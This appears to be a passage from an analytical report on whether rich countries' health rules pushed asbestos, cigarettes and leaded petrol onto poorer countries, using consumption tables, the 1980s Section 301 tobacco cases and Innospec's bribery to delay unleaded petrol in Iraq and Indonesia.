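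Lawsuits were a major reason for the wider retreat from asbestos. American workers with asbestos diseases sued manufacturers in growing numbers, and the claims pushed many companies into bankruptcy. Such lawsuits are a much greater risk for a multinational with property in the United States or Europe than for a company whose only factory is in a country where injured workers rarely sue.

In many places, including India, local entrepreneurs took over businesses that foreign corporations had started and kept the factories running at the same sites. They often kept the same customers too, so a multinational's departure need not have reduced asbestos use at all. Companies that gave up asbestos could also be at a disadvantage. Saint-Gobain's Brazilian subsidiary, which had switched to asbestos-free cement, faced stiff competition from national companies that still used asbestos in the states that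 had not banned it. A product rule covering every seller would have removed that disadvantage.

The remaining asbestos industry is smaller and more local. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is the only kind still traded internationally. Laurie Kazan-Allen of the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat (IBAS), a campaign group, has tracked the industry's trade body, the International Chrysotile Association. In 2013 the association had 23 directors from 16 countries. In 2025 it had no employees, only a president and three administrators, who came from a Russian mining company, a Kazakh one and a large Indian manufacturer. The industry still has some political influence, and friendly governments have repeatedly blocked the listing of chrysotile under a treaty on trade in hazardous substances.

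### How much asbestos the world went on using

American asbestos use fell from a peak of 803,000 tonnes in 1973 to an estimated 50 tonnes in 2025. All 50 tonnes came from old stocks and went to chemical plants that make chlorine. Dust limits, bans on particular products, lawsuits and better substitutes caused nearly all of this decline, rather than a general ban. The United States stopped imports of raw asbestos only in May 2024, when use was already down to about 100 tonnes a year.

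For other countries, Virta estimated use as production plus imports minus exports. This counts stored fibre as used, which can distort the figures for individual countries. Canada's 1980 figure, for example, is largely unsold stock, so the table below leaves Canada out of the rich group. Each group's total is the sum of Virta's national figures.

| Estimated use, thousand tonnes | 1980 | 2003 | Change |
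|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe, United States, Japan, Australia and New Zealand | 1,837 | 30 | −1,807 |
| Soviet Union, later its successor states | 1,470 | 839 | −631 |
| Asia and the Middle East, without Japan | 675 | 1,042 | +367 |
| Rest of the world | 746 | 198 | −548 |
| World | 4,729 | 2,109 | −2,620 |

The rich group cut its use by about 1.8 million tonnes. Asian use outside Japan reached 1.04 million tonnes in 2003, but it would have reached about 2.5 million if all of the use cut by the rich group had moved there (100% leakage). Even if rich countries' rules had caused the entire Asian increase, the leakage rate would be about 20% (367,000 of 1,807,000 tonnes). Counting only the Asian countries where use rose gives an increase of about 530,000 tonnes and a rate of 29%.

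Both figures include all the growth in China and India, as if rules in Europe and America had caused it, which favors the leakage argument. That growth would understate leakage only if Asian use would otherwise have fallen, which seems unlikely while so many Asian cities were growing. The denominator, the decline in rich countries, is less certain, because some of that decline would have happened without rules as plastic pipe and other materials improved. If rules caused only half of the decline, the 20% becomes about 40%, still well short of full displacement.

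Asian workers often had less protection, but at a leakage rate of 20%, asbestos used in Asia would have to be about five times as dangerous per tonne as asbestos used in rich countries to cancel the benefit of the bans.

The drop in world asbestos use is a poor measure of what health rules achieved, because the break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991 badly damaged many of its industries. Russia and Kazakhstan together mined 2 million tonnes of asbestos in 1991 and 744,000 in 1996. If use in the former Soviet countries had stayed at its 1980 level, the world would have used about 2.7 million tonnes in 2003, still 42% less than in 1980.

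The remaining asbestos use was increasingly in Asia. Asia and the Middle East, this time including Japan, used about 1.07 million tonnes in both 1980 and 2003, but their share of the world total rose from 23% to about half. Castleman put Asia's share at over 85% in 2016. Part of that gap is probably because Virta counted the whole of the former Soviet Union as Europe.

### Revised figures

Several of these numbers have changed since the USGS first published them. *Worldwide asbestos supply and consumption trends from 1900 to 2000* (Virta, 2003) put world use in 2000 at 1.48 million tonnes. The 2006 survey raised this to 2.04 million because trade records for many countries were missing from the first estimate. Comparing the old figure for 2000 with the newer one for 2003 therefore shows a false increase of more than 40% in three years.

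World asbestos use stayed near 2 million tonnes a year into the early 2010s, as some countries banned asbestos and others bought more. Use then fell to between 1.1 and 1.4 million tonnes a year from 2015 to 2024, according to the January 2025 edition of Flanagan's USGS summary, *Asbestos*. That edition put Russian output in 2024 at 600,000 tonnes. The February 2026 edition cut the Russian figure to 306,900 tonnes and estimated world use in 2025 at 930,000 tonnes.

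The cut to Russia's figure now looks like a mistake. Russia had averaged about 715,000 tonnes a year over the previous five years, and Kazan-Allen (2026), in *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain*, asked an informed source about the sudden collapse. The source replied in May that the low totals were "a bit of a mirage" and that newer data showed Russia producing at typical levels. Restoring the 600,000-tonne figure would raise world output in 2024 from 949,000 tonnes to about 1.24 million, very close to the 1.248 million that Russian sources reported for 2023, according to IBAS's *Crisis for Russia's Asbestos Producers?* (2025).

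The source is anonymous, and the USGS has temporarily paused posting its more detailed tables, according to its *Asbestos Statistics and Information* page. Still, about 1.2 million tonnes is a better guess for current use than 930,000. The difference matters for judging whether the industry is finally collapsing, but it matters little to the question of leakage, since the higher figure is roughly a quarter of the 1980 level and the lower one roughly a fifth.

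### Whether Western companies or new buildings drove Asian demand

One explanation for asbestos use in Asia is that companies moved the risk there. As legal pressure from regulators and courts grew at home, they needed to make money elsewhere, and poorer countries had weak rules and few lawsuits. There is good evidence that sellers had surplus fibre. South African producers reported unexpectedly large stocks in 1977, and Zimbabwe's stocks grew between 1978 and 1980. Such a surplus tends to lower prices and encourages sellers to look for new markets, as the Canadians did. Companies also kept selling products without warning labels in some countries after adding warnings to the same products elsewhere.

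The rival explanation is that growing cities needed many roofs and water pipes, and asbestos cement was cheap, durable and easy to make. Europe had used it in the same way when it rebuilt after the Second World War. *National Use of Asbestos in Relation to Economic Development* compares asbestos use with income across most of the world over eight decades. Use tended to rise with income until around 10,000 to 15,000 dollars a head, adjusted for prices, and then fall. High-income countries followed very similar paths at different times. This suggests that China and India would have bought a lot of asbestos whatever Europe did. The evidence isn't conclusive, because many countries reached that income at about the time the danger became widely known, so it is difficult to separate the two influences.

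The timing is more telling, and it suggests that Western companies were not pushing their unwanted fibre into poorer Asian countries. The rich countries in the table made more than half of their total cut between 1980 and 1985, when their use fell by about 980,000 tonnes. Use in the poorer Asian countries also fell in those years, from 675,000 tonnes to 575,000, according to Virta's figures. The big increase there came in the first half of the 1990s, mostly in China, where figures are unreliable but the building boom is not in doubt. By 2000 the rich countries had very little use left to displace.

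China also got most of its asbestos from its own mines. In 2003 it mined 350,000 tonnes and used about 492,000, and most of its imports came from Russia. Virta attributed the growth after 2000 in the main consuming countries to domestic demand for cheap building materials, except in Thailand, which exported large quantities of asbestos products. Thailand accounted for about 6% of world use. If Asian factories had mainly been doing work that rich countries had banned at home, many more countries would have exported asbestos products in large quantities, as Thailand did.

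The Soviet Union is the one better candidate for leakage in the early 1980s. Its asbestos use rose by 720,000 tonnes between 1980 and 1985, almost three-quarters of the amount by which rich countries' use fell. Most of the rise was probably due to central planning. A large new mining complex in the Orenburg region had opened in 1979 and reached full capacity in 1985. But Soviet exports fell by 290,000 tonnes over the same period, partly because foreign customers were giving up asbestos, and some of the fibre they no longer wanted may well have been used in Soviet roofing.

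Construction therefore explains the tonnage better than displacement does, and most Asian asbestos use follows the earlier pattern in rich countries after a lag. Displacement is more convincing as an explanation for why the lag has lasted so long, because exporters that have lost their old markets have a strong reason to fight for the remaining ones. Castleman suggested that Russian and Kazakh businesses with interests in Vietnam may be an important source of opposition to a ban there, and reported that the industry had threatened doctors in India, Thailand and Brazil with legal action for raising concerns.

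There are also signs of negative leakage. Allen and colleagues measured how long countries took to cut their asbestos use to a quarter of its peak. Britain, which peaked in 1960, took 25 years. Hungary peaked in 1980 and took 14, and Chile peaked in 1995 and took four. Across 49 countries, each year's delay in the peak raised the chance of reaching that point in any given year by about 4%. This estimate includes countries that had not yet cut their use that far, so it doesn't leave out the slow ones. Better knowledge of the danger must explain some of the acceleration, but Chile could also buy substitutes that barely existed when Britain began to cut back, such as fire-resistant aramid fibre, which reached the market only in the 1970s. Demand from the first countries to give up asbestos helped create the market for such materials.

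### What bans cost the countries that passed them

Allen and colleagues also tested whether bans damaged national economies. They compared economic growth in countries after a ban with growth in countries without one, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for good and bad years in the world economy. They found no statistically significant effect on national income growth.

This evidence is weaker than it may sound. The main estimate was a slowdown of about 1.2 percentage points, but it was so imprecise that it could easily be due to chance. A true effect of that size is hard to believe for such a small industry. In Italy, mining and utilities together made up only 3% of the economy before the ban, and asbestos was a fraction of that. A study of whole economies could therefore miss a disaster in a mining town, as the researchers acknowledged.

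For that reason they also looked at Quebec, where most of Canada's asbestos mines were. Income per person in the province did not drop after the last mines closed in 2011, but employment fell in the two mining regions, from 156,000 to 147,000 in Estrie and from 226,000 to about 219,000 in Chaudière-Appalaches. There was no similar fall in the rest of the province, and both regions were back to their earlier levels within two years.

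*Global Asbestos Disaster* estimates that the European Union loses productivity worth about 0.70% of its income to asbestos disease. A ban can't reduce that loss much for decades, because today's patients breathed in the dust long ago, but it prevents the same loss later.

The Quebec recovery is encouraging for other mining regions, but a region that closes its mines without government help might do worse. In 2012 the provincial government announced that it would put money into diversifying the local economy. Some people may also have moved away to find work. Allen and colleagues did not establish how much either contributed to the recovery.

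## Tobacco: how companies turned to foreign smokers

When Americans began to smoke less, the cigarette companies kept their American factories open and exported more. Between 1975 and 1995, cigarette consumption in the United States fell by about 20%, from 607 billion a year to 487 billion, but production rose by almost 15%. Exports made up the difference, growing by 370%, according to the economists Frank Chaloupka and Michaelyn Corbett in a chapter of *The Economics of Tobacco Control* (Abedian, van der Merwe and colleagues, 1998).

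Tobacco is a clearer case of redirected sales than Canadian asbestos, because the new customers more than replaced the old ones. In the 1980s the US government also helped the companies by using the threat of trade sanctions to get American cigarettes into Asian markets that had kept them out.

### Whether restrictions at home caused the move

Britain took cigarette advertising off television in 1965. That same year, the US Congress passed a law requiring a health warning on every cigarette packet, and a US ban on radio and television advertising took effect in January 1971. American consumption per adult fell from 4,345 cigarettes in 1963 to 2,926 in 1989, according to a law journal article, *Exporting Cigarettes* (Schwartz 1991). *Exporting Cigarettes* gives this decline as the reason companies turned to Asia, Eastern Europe and poorer countries.

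Falling sales must have made foreign customers more attractive, but restrictions were only one reason sales fell. *Trade and Health Issues* (1990), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), also lists higher taxes, health worries, and the growing unpopularity of smoking. The price of cigarettes before tax had more than tripled since 1980 as well.

Regulation at home doesn't easily explain when tobacco companies expanded abroad. A British and an American tobacco company founded British American Tobacco in 1902 to sell outside their home countries, decades before anyone restricted cigarettes for health reasons. The big rise in American exports, from about 64 billion cigarettes in 1986 to 142 billion in 1989, began fifteen years after the ban on broadcast advertising. Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, which had just opened their markets, accounted for 55% of the increase.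 American tobacco law changed little in those three years, apart from a ban on smoking on short flights.

Foreign markets were also attractive in their own right. People in developing countries smoked more as they got richer, whereas in rich countries those with higher incomes smoked less. The end of communist rule gave foreign companies a chance to supply the Soviet Union's roughly 70 million smokers, who bought about 420 billion cigarettes in 1990.

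Internal company documents show how much room for growth the companies saw abroad. *The Impact of Menthol Cigarettes on Smoking Initiation among Non-Smoking Young Females* reports that manufacturers identified women as critical to the growth of the market in Japan, where few women smoked. Documents about how to sell in Japan can't prove why the companies went there. The prospect of growth would very probably have drawn them abroad even without the decline at home, but the decline made them try harder.

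### How the United States opened Japan, Taiwan and South Korea

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US government investigate foreign practices that unfairly keep out American goods. The US Trade Representative, the official in charge of trade negotiations, can open a case at an industry's request or without one. If negotiations fail, the United States can restrict imports from the other country, which was a serious threat to an economy that sold a lot to Americans.

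The three main American exporters, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Brown & Williamson, had formed the US Cigarette Export Association in 1981. A 1918 law let them cooperate abroad in ways that antitrust law would have forbidden at home. Their main obstacles in Asia were state-controlled monopolies, which brought in a lot of government revenue and were protected by tariffs, quotas and distribution rules.

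The United States pressed Japan first. In September 1985 President Reagan, under pressure from Congress over the trade deficit, told the Trade Representative to open a case. In October 1986 Japan agreed to abolish its tariff on cigarettes and to end tax and distribution practices that disadvantaged foreign brands. The American share of the market rose from 3% to more than 13% in four years. The agreement did not change Japan's loose advertising rules.

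Taiwan's tariffs made foreign cigarettes three times as expensive as local ones, and foreign brands had less than 1% of the market. American officials said Taiwan had failed to keep an earlier agreement. In October 1986 Reagan ordered them to propose countermeasures, and Taiwan signed a new agreement less than seven weeks later. The new agreement required health warnings on packets and limited advertising to magazines and shops.

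South Korea made it a crime in 1982 to buy, sell or possess foreign cigarettes. The Cigarette Export Association filed a complaint in January 1988, and at least 28 senators signed letters urging the administration to act, citing Korea's large trade surplus with the United States. In May Korea agreed to open its market.

The Korean agreement went further than the other two because the United States got Korea to loosen a health measure as well as remove a trade barrier. Korea had banned nearly all cigarette advertising the year before. The agreement allowed some of it again, along with free samples, although it prohibited advertising to women and children and required health warnings. The two governments changed the agreement in 1995 so that Korea could restrict advertising more tightly, provided the rules applied equally to Korean and foreign brands.

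### The 1990 ruling on Thailand

Thailand kept its market mostly closed to foreign cigarettes for longer. Its state monopoly had been the only legal seller of manufactured tobacco since 1939, according to *Success Counteracting Tobacco Company Interference in Thailand*. In April 1988 the government told the monopoly to stop advertising. Foreign companies kept advertising, even though Thais could legally buy their cigarettes almost only in airport shops, so in February 1989 the government banned all cigarette advertising.

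Two months later the Cigarette Export Association asked the Trade Representative to win it the right to advertise as well as sell in Thailand. American and Thai health groups testified against the complaint at a hearing in Washington that September. Thailand did not give in, and in December the United States took the dispute over the import ban and cigarette taxes to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that then governed most world trade.

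In October 1990 a GATT panel ruled that Thailand's ban on imported cigarettes broke the treaty. Governments could restrict trade to protect health, but they had to treat foreign and domestic producers alike, and Thailand's own monopoly was still selling about 20 brands.

Thailand won on the health measures. The ruling allowed it to charge the same excise tax on foreign and Thai cigarettes and to ban all cigarette advertising, even though an advertising ban makes it harder for a new company to compete with an established one. In effect, Thailand could make its product rules as strict as it liked if they covered every seller.

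Thailand opened its market that November and in 1992 passed two strong tobacco laws, which restricted smoking in public places and banned free samples, vending machines, and tobacco logos on other products. American brands had only about 4% of the market in 1993, and cigarette consumption per person changed little in the early 1990s, although more women and young people smoked. Chaloupka and Corbett credit Thailand's laws with limiting the damage. Their explanation is reasonable, since the main difference from Japan was that the new brands could hardly advertise, but evidence from one country over a few years can't prove it.

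### Health policy at home and export promotion abroad

While the Trade Representative was opening these markets, the Department of Health and Human Services was trying to reduce smoking in the United States and abroad. GAO concluded in 1990 that US tobacco export policy and health policy worked "at cross purposes". Three federally funded programmes helped sell American tobacco abroad, but another federal agency, the Overseas Private Investment Corporation, had refused since 1984 to support cigarette companies' foreign projects because smoking was dangerous.

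The health department had no part in the committees that made trade policy. In February 1988 the Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, tried to hold a meeting of federal agencies on "Tobacco Trade Policies". White House officials, trade officials and some members of Congress objected. The meeting went ahead under the title "Tobacco and Health Internationally", without the State, Commerce and Agriculture officials who were meant to speak. The department's exclusion was partly its own choice, since it declined trade officials' invitation to take part in the Thai case and called cigarette exports a trade issue.

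Trade officials said they only wanted foreign countries to treat American cigarettes like local ones. They argued that cigarettes were legal and that the law gave them no grounds for turning the industry away. This is a fair defence of the case against Japan's tariff, but it doesn't cover American officials' resistance to health rules that would have applied to every brand.

In 1988 Taiwan wanted to ban cigarette promotions and magazine advertisements after a study found more smoking among women and young people, but American representatives there argued against it. In mid-1989, at the request of American companies, a US trade official asked Japan to delay new limits on television advertising, and Japan phased them in over two years instead. The Americans argued, correctly, that new brands need advertising more than established ones do, but in 1990 the GATT panel did not accept this as a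 reason to strike down Thailand's advertising ban.

GAO's *International Trade* (1992) found the same conflict still in place. Most federal controls on exporting harmful products exempted cigarettes, so packets for foreign smokers did not even need the health warning that Americans had seen since the 1960s. One sign of change was that a health department official joined the American delegation for talks with Taiwan in September 1992.

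### What open markets did to smoking

The companies said they were only taking customers from other brands. A Philip Morris spokeswoman claimed that people smoked the same number of cigarettes whether or not American brands were sold. If so, Section 301 moved profits from Asian monopolies to American companies and did little harm to health.

Chaloupka and Laixuthai (1996) tested this claim in *U.S. Trade Policy and Cigarette Smoking in Asia*, using yearly data from ten Asian countries between 1970 and 1991. They compared the four countries that had opened their markets under Section 301 with the other six. As in the comparison used to study asbestos bans and economic growth, they measured whether smoking in the four countries rose more after the agreements than the general trend and their growing incomes would predict.

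In 1991, the American share of their markets was seven times as large as it would have been without the agreements, and cigarette consumption per person was nearly 10% higher. Many smokers did switch brands, as the companies claimed, but the agreements also increased smoking, which the companies had said would not happen.

The estimate holds only if nothing else raised smoking in those four countries at about the same time. GAO noted that more women were taking paid jobs, and that the money and independence this gave them probably raised smoking too. The data also cover only a short period after the agreements, barely a year for Thailand. A true effect of 5% or 15% would not be surprising, but an effect of zero is hard to reconcile with what happened to prices and advertising. In Taiwan, both local and imported cigarettes became much cheaper after allowing for inflation. In Japan, American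 companies nearly doubled their spending on advertising and promotion between 1987 and 1990.

Figures from individual countries are less consistent. The share of Japanese men who smoked fell from 76% in 1975 to 61% in 1988, so the new competition did not stop men from quitting. But *Framing international trade and chronic disease* cites research by Honjo and Kawachi that found the decline in adult smoking stalled after the market opened and teenage girls smoked more. In Taiwan, consumption per person jumped in 1987, then fell somewhat but stayed above its old level. Korean consumption rose 6% in the year the market opened.

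One private survey in South Korea found that the share of teenage girls who smoked rose from 1.6% in 1988 to 8.7% in 1989. I expect differences in sampling explain some of this, because a fivefold rise in one year is very steep.

Opening a market doesn't always have this effect. *Trade Liberalization and Tobacco Control* (2014) describes a study of Southeast Asia from 1999 to 2012 that casts doubt on whether freer trade harms tobacco control. But it covered a later period, when many smokers could already buy foreign brands. Letting large advertisers into a market previously held by a complacent monopoly is a bigger change than lowering a tariff.

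The 10% estimate also allows a rough calculation of how much of the American decline extra smoking in Asia could have offset. Japan made about 265 billion cigarettes in 1988 and, with imports, probably smoked around 300 billion. If the other three countries together smoked as many again, which is a generous assumption, a 10% increase would account for about 55 billion of the 600 billion total. American consumption had fallen by a little over 100 billion since 1981, so extra smoking in these four countries could have offset at most about half of the decline, even though the companies had replaced all of their lost sales.

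### Selling to women, and the monopolies' reply

GAO could not tell from the advertisements it examined in 1992 whether companies were trying to attract non-smokers or children. Company documents provide more evidence about marketing to women, and *The strategic targeting of females by transnational tobacco companies in South Korea* uses them to reconstruct how Philip Morris sold Virginia Slims, its main women's brand worldwide.

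In a 1989 report, Philip Morris described South Korean sales of a light cigarette as growing at an impressive rate. The company planned to follow it with an even lower-tar version and a "super slim" cigarette. The super slim was meant to win customers from Finesse, the only imported brand that already had a high share of women among its smokers. By the mid-1990s, Virginia Slims and the super slims together were the second-largest imported brand in the country.

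Some of this was the brand switching that the companies described in public, which took smokers from Finesse without creating new ones. But few Korean women smoked, so a women's brand could not grow for long unless more women took up smoking. In a 1990 review of menthol cigarettes, Philip Morris observed that Salem did well among young women in markets where more of them were starting to smoke.

The local monopolies copied the newcomers. Japan Tobacco increased its advertising, and in one large television region that included Tokyo, cigarettes rose from 138th place in total advertising time in 1983 to 11th in 1989. The Korean monopoly launched women's brands called Lilac, Jade and Rose. Taiwan's monopoly bought more American tobacco to improve its cigarettes. Sales figures for American cigarettes therefore understate the effect, because competition also made the old monopolies better at selling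 cigarettes.

Section 301 helped turn Japan Tobacco from a protected national monopoly into another multinational seeking smokers abroad. The company's imported Mild Seven brand outsold Virginia Slims in South Korea, and in 1999 the company bought R.J. Reynolds's business outside the United States.

### Limits on promotion, and the tobacco treaty

The Clinton administration stopped using Section 301 for cigarettes. Its first Trade Representative, Mickey Kantor, said his office would no longer oppose foreign health measures on tobacco, even ones that violated trade agreements. Congress made part of this policy law in the Doggett amendment to a spending act for 1998. The amendment barred agencies funded by the act from promoting tobacco exports or seeking to remove foreign limits on tobacco marketing. In February 1998 the government told its embassies to support tobacco control in their host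 countries.

American government help for the tobacco industry shrank in the 1990s but did not end. The amendment made an exception for restrictions that did not apply equally to all tobacco products of the same type. Tariffs apply only to imports, so the exception lets the government negotiate to remove them. Nearly all American trade agreements have reduced or abolished partner countries' tobacco tariffs, according to *Corporate power and the international trade regime preventing progressive policy action*. In 2014, the United States also objected to planned tobacco laws in Jamaica and Ireland, arguing that they would break intellectual property rules.

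The broader response was the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty that member countries of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2003. It requires each country that joins to ban all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship within five years, as far as its constitution permits. Where it has the legal and technical means, the country must also stop tobacco advertising from its territory that reaches people abroad. This addresses a weakness of the early American and British rules, which did not protect smokers in other countries.

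Tobacco companies argued that the treaty would conflict with trade law and commissioned several legal opinions to support the claim, as *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector* describes. In 2002, a joint report by WHO and the World Trade Organization found that none of the proposed measures was inherently inconsistent with trade rules. The Thai ruling had already supported that conclusion.

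The treaty now has 182 countries and the European Union as members, but the United States has never ratified it. It also doesn't stop anyone from exporting cigarettes. Treaties on dangerous chemicals and waste require the importing country's consent for some exports, but no treaty does this for tobacco.

### Smoking rates and numbers of smokers today

WHO (2025) estimates tobacco use from 2,034 national surveys. The rates below are for people aged 15 and over, adjusted for age differences between countries' populations.

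| Countries by income | Used tobacco, 2000 | Used tobacco, 2024 | Tobacco users in 2024, millions | Cigarette smokers in 2024, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 34.6% | 19.7% | 215 | 177 |
| Upper-middle | 27.5% | 21.5% | 503 | 477 |
| Lower-middle | 45.3% | 20.4% | 435 | 163 |
| Low | 21.9% | 12.1% | 49 | 30 |
| World | 33.1% | 19.5% | 1,202 | 847 |

About four-fifths of the world's tobacco users live outside high-income countries, but the rate of tobacco use has fallen in every income group, and fastest in lower-middle-income countries. The rate in those countries is a poor measure of the cigarette companies' success because most tobacco users there don't smoke cigarettes. Many chew tobacco or use other smokeless products.

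The number of tobacco users worldwide fell from 1,379 million in 2000 to 1,202 million in 2024, even though the population grew. If redirected sales had fully offset the decline in rich countries, the total would have fallen only if smoking elsewhere was dropping for other reasons.

Between 2000 and 2024 the number of tobacco users fell by about 118 million in Europe and the Americas. It rose by about 54 million in Africa, the Eastern Mediterranean and the Western Pacific, the three regions where it went up. Even if companies that had lost customers in Europe and the Americas caused that entire increase through marketing, it would have offset only about 46% of the fall. Most of the increase was probably due to population growth, since the share of people using tobacco fell in all three regions.

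These figures don't show that the marketing did no harm, because smoking in those regions might have fallen further without it. They also begin in 2000, after the expansion of the 1980s and 1990s. World cigarette consumption rose by about 50% between 1975 and 1996, and the rate of tobacco use in 2000 already included anyone who had started smoking because of Section 301.

Much of the remaining tobacco use is in countries where it has been slow to fall. The decline has been slowest in upper-middle-income countries, a group that includes China. In the 1990s, people in China smoked about a third of the world's cigarettes. The Chinese market was still closed to American companies then, and smokers there bought almost entirely Chinese brands, so American advertising limits did not create that demand.

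## Leaded petrol: why poorer countries used it for decades longer

Tetraethyl lead stops *knock*, the damaging vibration that low-grade petrol causes in an engine. A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knock, and adding a little tetraethyl lead was a cheap way to raise the rating, typically by 6 to 12 points. General Motors chemists discovered the effect in December 1921. The lead came out of the exhaust as fine particles, which harm children's brains and raise adults' blood pressure. By the 1970s and 1980s, virtually every country added lead to its petrol, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*.

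Rich countries then gave up leaded petrol, while many poorer ones kept using it, in Algeria's case until 2021. Nearly all of this was lagging use rather than offshoring, because drivers in places like Lagos and Jakarta were using leaded petrol before the first American restriction and carried on afterwards. Most of the additive they burned came from a factory in Cheshire, in north-west England. The length of the lag needs explaining, since the trade came to depend on one company that two rich governments could have regulated.

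### How catalytic converters changed the market

The US government made the sale of unleaded petrol mandatory in 1974 to protect catalytic converters. New cars were starting to have these exhaust devices, which remove carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and other pollutants. Lead ruins the catalyst inside, and a single tankful of leaded petrol can be enough to do it, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Every new car with a converter needed unleaded petrol, so the market for leaded petrol shrank as older cars were scrapped.

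Health later became the main argument for removing lead. The *Implementer's Guide to Phasing Out Lead in Gasoline*, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published for foreign officials in 1999, describes a 1984 study that found the benefits of removing lead far exceeded the costs. The US government then cut the permitted amount from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.5 in July 1985 and to 0.1 in January 1986. Little leaded petrol remained by the time it banned the fuel outright in the mid-1990s.

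Most of the dates below up to 2001 come from governments' replies to a questionnaire, compiled in UNEP's *Progress in Phasing Out Lead in Gasoline* (2002).

| Country or region | End of leaded petrol for road vehicles |
|---|---|
| Brazil | January 1989 |
| Canada | December 1990 |
| Guatemala | April 1991 |
| United States | 1995–1996 |
| Japan | April 1996 |
| Nicaragua | August 1996 |
| European Union | January 2000, with extensions to 2005 for members that needed them |
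| Chile | April 2001 |
| Indonesia | 2005 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2006 |
| Algeria | July 2021 |

*Finally, the end of leaded gas* (Lobet, 2021) names Japan as the first country to ban leaded petrol, in 1980, but Japan's reply to UNEP gives the year as 1996.

Income doesn't fully explain the order in which countries phased out leaded petrol, since Brazil, Guatemala and Nicaragua all finished before Britain, which stopped general sales in 1999. Some small countries also switched without passing any law. The Bahamas told UNEP that it had gone unleaded mainly because the United States had, and Nauru began importing only unleaded petrol in 1999 because it cost less. These are cases of negative leakage, because once refiners were making unleaded petrol for large markets, small importers could buy it too.

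There is little sign that bans in rich countries raised lead use elsewhere. Asbestos producers had been left with unsold fibre, but tetraethyl lead stayed very profitable. Its last manufacturer made $16.2 million on sales of $30.9 million in the first half of 2017, according to Unearthed's *British company still exporting dangerous lead petrol* (2017), which suggests it was not trying to get rid of a surplus. If the bans did raise lead use elsewhere, it was more likely because the supplier fought politically to keep its remaining customers, as the asbestos exporters did.

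### Why the switch took so long

A refinery that stopped adding lead had to raise the octane another way. It could blend in high-octane ingredients such as alcohols and ethers, or build new units to convert low-octane parts of the crude oil into higher-octane ones. The EPA guide put the extra cost at between half a cent and two cents a litre, which was less than drivers would save on maintenance. Its timetables ranged from six months or less with imported ingredients to three to five years if the country waited for new refinery units.

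Refineries had to pay for the equipment, though, while the savings went to motorists. The World Bank thought countries could convert within five years and that the challenge was to change the incentives of refineries and drivers, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government World Bank urges lead phaseout*. A single refinery could delay a full phaseout, as in Egypt. The country cut leaded petrol from 84% of sales in 1995 to 8% in 2001, and only one of its nine refineries still added lead, but the government expected converting it to take until as late as 2007.

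State companies ran the refineries in Indonesia, Iraq and Algeria, so the government that would have to order the switch to unleaded petrol would also have to pay for it. State ownership also meant that a few officials chose the additive for the whole country.

Drivers worried that unleaded petrol would damage their engines. Lead protects valve seats, the metal rings that the engine's valves close against, and in laboratory tests unleaded petrol could damage them in extreme cases. On the road this affected a negligible share of cars, and a mechanic could fix it by fitting hardened rings. Lead also corrodes valves, spark plugs and exhaust systems, so most owners of old cars would have saved money by switching to unleaded. But owners who couldn't easily replace their cars may not have wanted to risk damaging them.

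Associated Octel, which later became Innospec and made 80% of the world's tetraethyl lead in 1996, encouraged these doubts. Pearce (1997) reported in *Heavy Responsibility* that the company openly promoted leaded petrol in developing countries and told governments that unleaded fuel suited only cars with catalytic converters. Cars with converters need unleaded petrol, but cars without them can use it too. Octel also warned that some lead-free petrol would contain more benzene, which causes cancer. Refiners could avoid this by choosing different processes, and the World Bank considered benzene less worrying than lead.

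It is hard to tell how much this advice mattered compared with the ordinary reluctance to spend money on a refinery, though the company evidently thought delay was worth paying for.

### The bribes in Iraq and Indonesia

Innospec Inc., a Delaware company, made tetraethyl lead through a British subsidiary at Ellesmere Port in Cheshire. By 2001 it was the only major manufacturer, according to the Court of Appeal's *Serious Fraud Office v Papachristos & Anor* (2014). The court described lead for road fuel as a "sunset industry", very profitable but with a limited future. Innospec was also developing lead-free additives, but prosecutors argued that it promoted them only as much as it needed to have something to sell when lead ended.

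In March 2010 Innospec pleaded guilty in Washington, and its subsidiary in London, to charges arising from the bribery of foreign officials. The fullest account is the complaint by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets (SEC, 2010). Innospec neither admitted nor denied the complaint's allegations, but it admitted much of the same conduct in the criminal cases.

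Between 2000 and 2007, Innospec paid about $6.3 million in bribes and promised another $2.9 million, in return for contracts worth about $177 million. It made a profit of about $60 million on those contracts.

In Iraq, the bribes began under the UN's Oil for Food Programme, which let the sanctioned country sell oil to buy humanitarian supplies. Innospec secretly added 10% to its prices and passed the money back to Iraqi ministries. After the programme ended, oil officials demanded 2% of an order's value before they would arrange payment for it. In 2005, the company's agent wrote, "We are sharing most of our profits with Iraqi officials."

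In 2006 Iraq tested MMT, a rival additive that contains manganese instead of lead. Innospec paid its agent $155,000 to make sure that MMT failed. The agent reported that it had failed "against all odds", and in January 2008 Iraq signed a new long-term contract for the lead additive. The contract collapsed because of the American investigation into the company.

The Indonesian scheme rewarded delay even more directly. Innospec agreed to pay one official $40 for every tonne that Indonesia ordered above 4,000 tonnes, and $50 for every tonne above 5,000, so the official could expect to earn more the longer the country kept buying lead. In 2000 and 2001 the company also sent $700,000 to a Swiss bank account in exchange for all the lead business of Pertamina, the state oil company.

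By May 2004 Indonesia was planning to switch to unleaded petrol the following January. An employee of Innospec's Indonesian agent wrote that the agent was working hard to stop the switch and might need extra money for "Lead Defense activities". In January 2005 the agent secured a final order of 446 tonnes, for which Innospec agreed to pay an official $300,000. According to Rob de Jong, who led UNEP's campaign against leaded petrol, the idea was to leave refineries with a stockpile so that they would have a reason to keep up demand for leaded fuel.

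Indonesia did switch to unleaded petrol in 2005, so this last effort delayed the change by less than a year, if at all. The earlier bribes may have delayed it longer. According to The Independent's *British chemical firm Innospec fined for Indonesia bribes*, Lord Justice Thomas, who sentenced the British subsidiary, said that a major purpose of the payments was to delay the end of leaded petrol in Indonesia. In 2014 Judge Goymer of Southwark Crown Court sent three former executives to prison. In remarks reproduced in *Supersize me* (2014), Goymer called the delay a direct consequence of the company's actions but did not estimate its length.

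### How the UN partnership ended road use

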